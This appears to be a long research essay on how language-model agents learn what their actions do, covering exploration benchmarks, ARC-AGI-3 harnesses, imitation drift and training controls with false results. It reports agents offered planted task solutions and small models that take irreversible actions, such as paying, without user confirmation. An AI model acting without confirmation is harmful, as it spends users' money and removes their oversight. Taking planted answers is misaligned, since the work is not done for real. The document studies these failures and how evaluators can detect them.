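Ostrovski and colleagues based the tandem on an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. One kitten walked around a drum, and a mechanism carried a second kitten along a matching path in a small gondola, so that both saw much the same things. Only the kitten that walked developed a normal ability to guide its movements by sight. But the passenger may have paid less attention, since nothing it saw depended on what it did. The experiment also concerns how a young animal learns to coordinate its eyes and limbs, which is quite different from learning what a command does.

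Children sometimes trust the results of their own actions over the results of other people's. In 2005, Tamar Kushnir and Alison Gopnik showed preschool children toys that sometimes made a machine light up and play music. Sometimes the experimenter put a toy on the machine, and sometimes the child did. When a child's own results conflicted with how often the toys worked overall, children tended to go by their own results. They may have remembered their own results better. Or they may have had a good reason, because a child knows why they chose a toy when they did but can't be sure why the experimenter did.

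The toy aeroplane experiment described earlier, published by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues in 2010, is the closest of these studies to the sceptic's argument. Two-year-olds learned to predict when the plane would spin but didn't push the block to make it spin. Some of them may have had trouble with the request rather than with understanding what made the plane spin.

The children in both studies already had experience of acting. A two-year-old who watches a block slide across a stage has been pushing things for most of their life, so that experiment can't show what someone who had never acted would learn from watching. A model trained only on text is a better test of that.

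### Agents that find useful information and ignore it

Current agents don't always look around enough to learn how their surroundings differ from what they have read. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, call this premature exploitation. To measure it, they put an agent into a simulated environment with no task and 100 steps in which to explore. They had listed in advance the places, objects and rules that a good explorer should find there, and scored the agent by:

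coverage = number of listed facts found / number of listed facts

For a server, the list might include where the log is, which account the agent uses, whether it can restart anything, and whether its machine serves the public website. An agent that finds out three of the four has 75% coverage.

Many of the models with public weights explored little. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. This makes sense if training rewards an agent only for finishing, since it then gains nothing by learning more than the task requires. Ye and colleagues got agents to explore more broadly by rewarding coverage as well. Giving these agents time to explore before they received a task then improved their results. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) reports that too little exploration limits agents' knowledge of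 their environment more than failure to recall what they have found.

An agent that finds something won't necessarily use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three established benchmarks. For command-line tasks and software repairs, they added a file called "solution.sh" to the agent's folder. For tasks with everyday apps, they added a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted an agent as using the solution even if it only opened the file.

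| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Software repairs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps | Over 90% | At most 6% |

The ranges cover three models from 2025. With the everyday apps, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 98% of its runs and called the command in 0.5%, although it completed only about 40% of its tasks.

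An agent might leave such a file alone because it regards using it as cheating, and these figures can't rule that out. But the effect of reasoning makes this less likely to be the full explanation, at least at the command line. With a small reasoning budget, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw there, compared with 46% with a large one. An agent that avoided solutions only because using them seemed like cheating would have no obvious reason to use more of them when it reasoned for longer.

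Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files improved their success at software repairs but made them less likely to use the solutions they saw. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents fall back on habits learned for a familiar tool instead of examining their surroundings. The effect also appeared in a model that had not encountered the editor in its latest round of training, so the habit probably came from earlier training. An agent that has read many accounts of how people normally repair programs may start a repair easily but have trouble noticing that its own situation is unusual.

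### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It directly tests whether an agent can experiment, using 135 simple games made for it, without instructions or a stated goal. The agent sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who are new to the game.

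Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Both often noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, but failed to see how this could help them win. They also mistook the games for ones they had read about, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus had a wrong idea of what clicking did but completed the first level anyway, because the level happened to be possible to complete despite that mistake. It kept the same idea in the second level and got stuck.

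The harness caused part of the trouble. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old history with a summary, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Losing reasoning and history may also have caused some of the confusion that ARC Prize had seen in GPT-5.5, which kept switching between theories of what kind of game it was playing.

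In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the model writes the rules it suspects a game follows as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plans its moves inside the program. This method scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It retried any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. The models' weights didn't change, so the improvement came from a better procedure for experimenting and from the second attempts.

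By September, a model could do nearly as well without this procedure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the foundation's unpublished games. One let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while the other also kept its reasoning between moves.

| Reasoning setting | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
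| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better the longer it reasoned when it had only its notes, but reasoning longer made almost no difference when its earlier reasoning was preserved. Those scores were so close to 100% that they left little room for a difference. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels and wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules.

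*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the higher score and notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. But the second harness preserved what Astra had already worked out and gave it no information about the games, so the difference in scores shows how much an agent can lose when it forgets its own experiments. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with this kind of harness.

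These scores show that current agents can learn the rules of a new environment from their own actions within one session, but not that they learned how to do this by reading, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve acting. Chinchilla had no such training, so its result, though far more modest, is clearer evidence of what a model can learn from text. Researchers could separate the two influences in a current model by giving it ARC-AGI-3 games before and after its training as an agent, with the same harness and the same examples of experimentation in the prompt.

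Sutton objects that an agent may forget what it learned once a session ends. A harness can partly meet this objection by letting the agent keep files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on a model with public weights, that tests ideas about a game in short batches of actions. It writes down the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, and can read these files after the original exchange has left its context. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. An agent that investigates a company's server could leave similar notes for the next session, recording what happened on that server, through that harness and under that account.

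## Training a model on its own actions and checking what that adds

Notes from an earlier session help an agent only if the harness supplies them again. Developers can make such lessons last by training the model on what happened when it acted. This usually raises the agent's scores, but control experiments from 2026 show that scores can rise without the agent knowing any better what its actions do.

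### Why imitation drifts

Suppose an agent has learned to repair servers by imitating administrators, and on the third step of a repair it edits the settings file of the wrong program. Administrators seldom do this, so their records contain few examples of someone noticing the mistake and undoing it. The agent is therefore more likely to get the next step wrong too, which would take it even further from anything in the records. Errors can compound in this way even when the agent sees everything the administrators saw, so hidden variables are not the cause.

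Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2011. Write T for the number of steps in a task, and e for the chance of a mistake at any step where the learner is still in a situation the expert would have reached. In the worst case, the learner never finds its way back after its first mistake, which then spoils up to T steps. It has T chances to make that mistake, so:

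Plain imitation: expected mistakes ≤ T × e × T = T²e

With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the limit is 25 mistakes, or half of all steps. A closer count gives about 13, because a mistake near the end can affect only the few steps that remain. Either way, doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the limit.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations the learner reached, train on the answers and repeat. The error rate e now describes the learner's own situations, including the ones it got into by mistake, so the errors only add up:

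Corrected in its own situations: expected mistakes ≤ T × e

The same numbers now give 0.5. The full bound also includes a constant factor that depends on how much damage a single mistake does. If an agent deletes a database that nobody can restore, that one mistake can ruin the whole task, and the advantage over plain imitation may disappear. It may also be hard to get e as low as 0.01 in the situations the learner's own actions lead to, because there are many more ways to get a repair wrong than right.

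A language model may drift less than it would in the worst case, because many forum threads show how people got themselves out of trouble. Few developers can have an expert correct every step, but recording how the environment responds is much easier.

### From trial actions to reinforcement learning

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) begin with an expert's recorded runs. At each step, they also carry out several actions the expert didn't take and record what each one leads to, without scoring the results. The model usually proposes these actions itself, but in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the researchers draw eight at random from the allowed actions for each of 21,031 expert steps.

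The model learns from these results in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the result of each action and then learns to imitate the expert. In the second, it sees what the expert's action and the alternatives led to, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on both the explanation and the expert's action.

Both methods beat plain imitation in all eight environments, for each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from less than 1 to 18 percentage points. Where rewards were available, the researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The table shows the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

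| Training before reinforcement learning | Success before it | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.8% |
| Imitating the expert | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Predicting results, then imitating | 58.6% | 91.4% |
| Reflecting on results while imitating | 58.2% | 89.8% |

Without earlier training, Llama almost never succeeded, so there were almost no successes for the rewards to reinforce. The proof about the three-card game similarly requires the starting policy to give every action some chance. A little initial success can be enough, though. Qwen2.5 7B succeeded in 0.8% of its attempts before any training and in 64.8% after reinforcement learning alone.

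Reflection helped only when the model had seen the results. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama explain the expert's actions without trying the alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. They think the explanations may have contained invented facts.

Seeing the results creates a different risk. In one of the paper's printed training examples, a customer gives her name and postcode, and the expert looks up her account. The model's explanation for choosing this action includes the customer's ID, which only the lookup could have returned. A model trained on this text learns to write down a result before making the call that produces it. The reflection method still improved the scores, so such examples evidently didn't outweigh the useful ones.

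*Counterfactual Distillation* (Ge, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without an expert. After a failure, the model picks the step where it went wrong and writes itself a short lesson. The software restores the environment to that step, and the model chooses again with the lesson in view. The model then trains on the new choice without seeing the lesson. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, alternating this method with reinforcement learning raised success by 8 points over reinforcement learning alone.

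This method can bring back the hidden variable. Suppose a model opens box 1, finds the frog, notes that the prize is in box 2, then goes back and opens box 2. If training keeps the second choice but drops the note, the model is trained on a record of a player who already knew where the prize was. A lesson such as "restarts on this system need approval" doesn't cause this problem as long as it also holds the next time. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it suits a practice server better than one that customers use.

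### Learning from recorded and simulated environments

A model can get better at predicting the results of its own actions without taking any during training. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a model was trained to predict what environments would return in recorded runs, without making any tool calls. This training raised the share of its predictions that were correct when it worked as an agent from 69.9% to 78.3%. Its success rate on command-line tasks also rose from 33% to 40%, and it solved the mail-server task it had failed before.

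Here, records of other runs improved a model's predictions about its own commands, which the strong reading of the sceptic's second premise rules out. But the records came from agents that used tools, so they were much closer to the model's own situation than an administrator's forum post is.

The researchers also trained a model to predict only command-line results. After 100 training steps, its prediction score had risen from 32.8 to 47.0 for the command line, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software projects, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for tools offered through MCP. They conclude that the model learned how environments respond in general.

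That is probably part of the explanation. But command-line practice can't teach a model what is currently on the web, which is mostly what it lacks when predicting search results. The gains also appeared within the first ten training steps, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to answer this kind of question, including which details to give and in what format.

The same team then used its prediction model as a simulated search engine. It trained two copies of the same agent, one on simulated searches in 1,000 invented worlds and the other on a live search engine. Both then had to compile tables of facts from the real web. On a measure of how correct and complete the entries were, the copy trained in the simulator scored 50.3% and the copy trained on the live search engine scored 45.6%, up from 34.0% before training.

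An agent therefore doesn't have to practise on the real system to become good at using it. This seriously undermines the claim that only real interaction can produce a competent agent. Real interaction was still needed, because the simulator learned from more than 10 million recorded runs in real environments, but those runs didn't have to be the agent's own.

The comparison also doesn't show that simulated results are generally better than real ones. The researchers had told the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end of training, that agent opened about 4 pages per task, while the agent trained on the live engine opened about 1.5. Training on a live engine whose summaries also left out complete answers might have produced the same habit.

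For MCP tools, ordinary simulation barely helped. Success fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on one benchmark and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on another. When the researchers gave the simulator instructions based on real runs, including what was in the databases and who had which permissions, success reached 36.1% and 33.8%. These instructions also deliberately added difficulties such as errors, so better facts may not explain all of the improvement. The results still fit the other evidence that a general way of working carries over more easily than the details of a particular system.

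### When false results help almost as much as true ones

The agents in these experiments performed better after training on results, but this doesn't prove that a better understanding of consequences was the reason. Training can also teach an agent to write commands in the right format, consider more than one option, or stop repeating itself. To find out how much the content of the results matters, a researcher has to repeat the training with false results and keep everything else the same.

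In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026), Che, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict what the game ALFWorld returned after each action, using 20,000 recorded steps from another model's runs. They rewarded one version when its prediction was close to the true result. For a second version, they swapped the results between steps, so it might be rewarded for predicting an open fridge after an action that had picked up a book. They rewarded a third version according to a coin flip. All the models then played the game.

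| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success in one attempt without a list of allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched results | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training on mismatched results made the model much worse at predicting the game than it had been before training, yet it kept about 89% of the gain in success. The model trained with random rewards kept 73%. When the researchers removed the list of allowed actions, so the models had to write their own commands, the version trained on true results did worst of the three. That condition is closer to command-line work, where no harness can list every possible command.

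Before training, 63% of Qwen's steps failed to produce an action in the game, often because the command was malformed or impossible at that moment. After training, 14% to 20% failed, depending on the version. The untrained model also spent a quarter of its steps in loops, while the trained versions spent 2% to 3%. All the trained versions compared possible actions more often before choosing. These changes may explain the gains, and an agent can make all of them without learning what any particular action does.

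The mismatched results came from the same game, so they could still teach the model the game's vocabulary and objects. Random rewards carry no such information, which makes their effect harder to explain. The algorithm has the model write several responses to each prompt and shifts it towards those that scored above the group's average. When coin flips determine the scores, a response's content doesn't affect its score, but the updates still change the model.

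*Spurious Rewards*, by Rulin Shao and colleagues, which Che and colleagues cite, found that random rewards could greatly improve the mathematics scores of some Qwen2.5 models but did little for Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues suspect that such training brings out habits a model already has. Che and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model from 2024 with only 7 billion parameters, and their other test of random rewards, with web pages as images, also used a Qwen2.5 model. We therefore can't assume that a current frontier model would gain as much from false results, particularly if it already writes valid commands.

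### Why another control gave the opposite result

The benefit of true results was much clearer in a different experiment with an even smaller Qwen2.5 model, of 1.5 billion parameters. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the model by reinforcement learning on whole tasks. They also trained it to predict what the environment returned after its own actions, which took only about 2% more time. As a control, they shuffled the results among the actions.

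The fraction of the improvement that depends on correct results is:

(score with true results − score with mismatched results) / (score with true results − score without prediction training)

| Experiment | Without prediction training | True results | Mismatched results | Fraction that needs true results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, household game | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 11% |
| Lu and colleagues, household game | 70.0% | 77.9% | 72.2% | 72% |
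| Lu and colleagues, online shop | 60.6% | 68.6% | 61.2% | 93% |

When Lu and colleagues trained the model to predict random text instead of an action's real result, it did about as well as it had without any prediction training. So a Qwen2.5 model doesn't improve with just any additional training.

Different starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. Che and colleagues compared their trained models with one that mostly failed to produce an action, so almost any suitable practice could help. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with one that had already learned to play from rewards for whole tasks. Once an agent has learned the format and stopped repeating the same actions, it has less to gain from general practice, and knowing what its actions do may matter more. But this explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in whose actions the model predicted and in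 how training used the predictions.

Training on true results can even do harm. Lu and colleagues found that the standard way of training on text lowered success in the online shop to 57.2%, lower than with reinforcement learning alone. It put too much weight on details nobody could predict, such as product names and random codes. Their own method gives less weight to words the model finds very unlikely. An agent gains little by memorising the process number a server printed after a restart, but it needs to learn that the number changes.

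Zhang and colleagues didn't run a control with mismatched results, so we can't tell exactly how much of their improvement came from knowledge of consequences, but one of their comparisons gives a rough estimate. When they trained Llama to prefer the expert's actions over the alternatives, without showing it what either led to, it gained 5.8 points on WebShop and 2.3 on ALFWorld. When they trained it to predict the results, it gained 11.3 and 5.4 points. Information about results may therefore account for about half of the improvement, although the training without results soon became unstable and the researchers had to use its best early version.

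### Learning a tool's name instead of its effect

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) shows how a model can learn to handle its tools safely without learning what makes an action dangerous. The researchers built a simulated office in which each tool has a label recording whether it only calculates, only reads, makes a change that a later call can correct, or does something irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. A second label records whether calling the tool twice has the same effect as calling it once.

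A program uses these labels to replay an agent's calls and check three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat an action if doing so would have a second effect, and must read current information before changing it. The check doesn't need a human judge or another language model.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate about 6,000 correct solutions generated by a program and about 15,000 public examples of tool use, so it did not learn from its own attempts. Its success rate on office tasks of the kinds it was trained on rose from 53% to 99%. Before this training, the model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and afterwards it took none.

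They then gave the model 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Success rose from 74% to 83%, but irreversible actions without confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24. A version trained on less carefully filtered public examples took 37 such actions. When told to buy something, the trained models paid without asking first in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks, depending on the version.

A developer who looked only at the success rates would have missed this. Kovalenko and Redchych point out that their training never showed the model the effect labels, so the model seems to have learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. A model that had learned to ask before any irreversible action would have had reason to ask before spending the user's money, whatever the tool was called.

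To reduce unconfirmed actions, the researchers wrote the tools' effects into their descriptions and used different tool names in a third of the simulated office examples. Unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't fulfil, did so far more reliably but took 64 irreversible actions in the shop without asking.

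Training against examples of mistakes gave mixed results. One method reduced unconfirmed actions in the shop to 5, but success fell to 67%. These models are small, and a larger one might connect "place order" with "delete event" more easily. But an agent trained on its own actions could develop the same problem. If every irreversible tool in its practice environment has a familiar name, it will earn the same rewards whether it asks for confirmation because of the tool's name or because of its effect.

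### Checks on training that claims to teach consequences

If a developer says that training taught an agent what its actions do, an evaluator should ask the developer to repeat the training with false results, once with results swapped between actions and once with random rewards. All three versions should start from an agent that already writes valid commands. If they do equally well, the training may still be useful, but the scores are not evidence that the agent knows more about what its actions do. The evaluator should also ask for the same comparison on a model from another family, because Qwen2.5 may be unusual.

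The evaluator should test a model's predictions separately from its success at the task, using machines and tools not used in training. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on mismatched results played the game almost as well as the one trained on true results, but the difference was immediately clear from its predictions.

The evaluator should also test whether the agent uses its predictions, by changing what a tool does and seeing whether the agent's choices change. Suppose the agent has two tools for removing old files, one that moves them to a recycling bin and one that deletes them permanently, and it has been using the first. The evaluator swaps the tools' names and corrects their descriptions. An agent that chose the tool for its effect will switch to the tool's new name, while one that only learned a habit will keep using the familiar name and permanently delete the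 files.

An evaluator should score safety separately from task success, because an agent can achieve the user's goal and still act unsafely. The evaluator can replay the agent's tool calls and count irreversible actions taken without confirmation, repeated payments, and changes made without reading the current state. It should do this before and after training, on both familiar and unfamiliar tools.

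If the agent practised in a simulator, the evaluator also needs to know what the simulator was based on. If the simulator and the agent both learned from the same text, they can share a mistake, such as a wrong idea about how a mail server handles recipients. The simulator's results would then always match the agent's wrong prediction, and practice would only make the agent more certain of it. At least some of the final test should therefore run on a real copy of the system, with the software and account permissions the agent will have in use.
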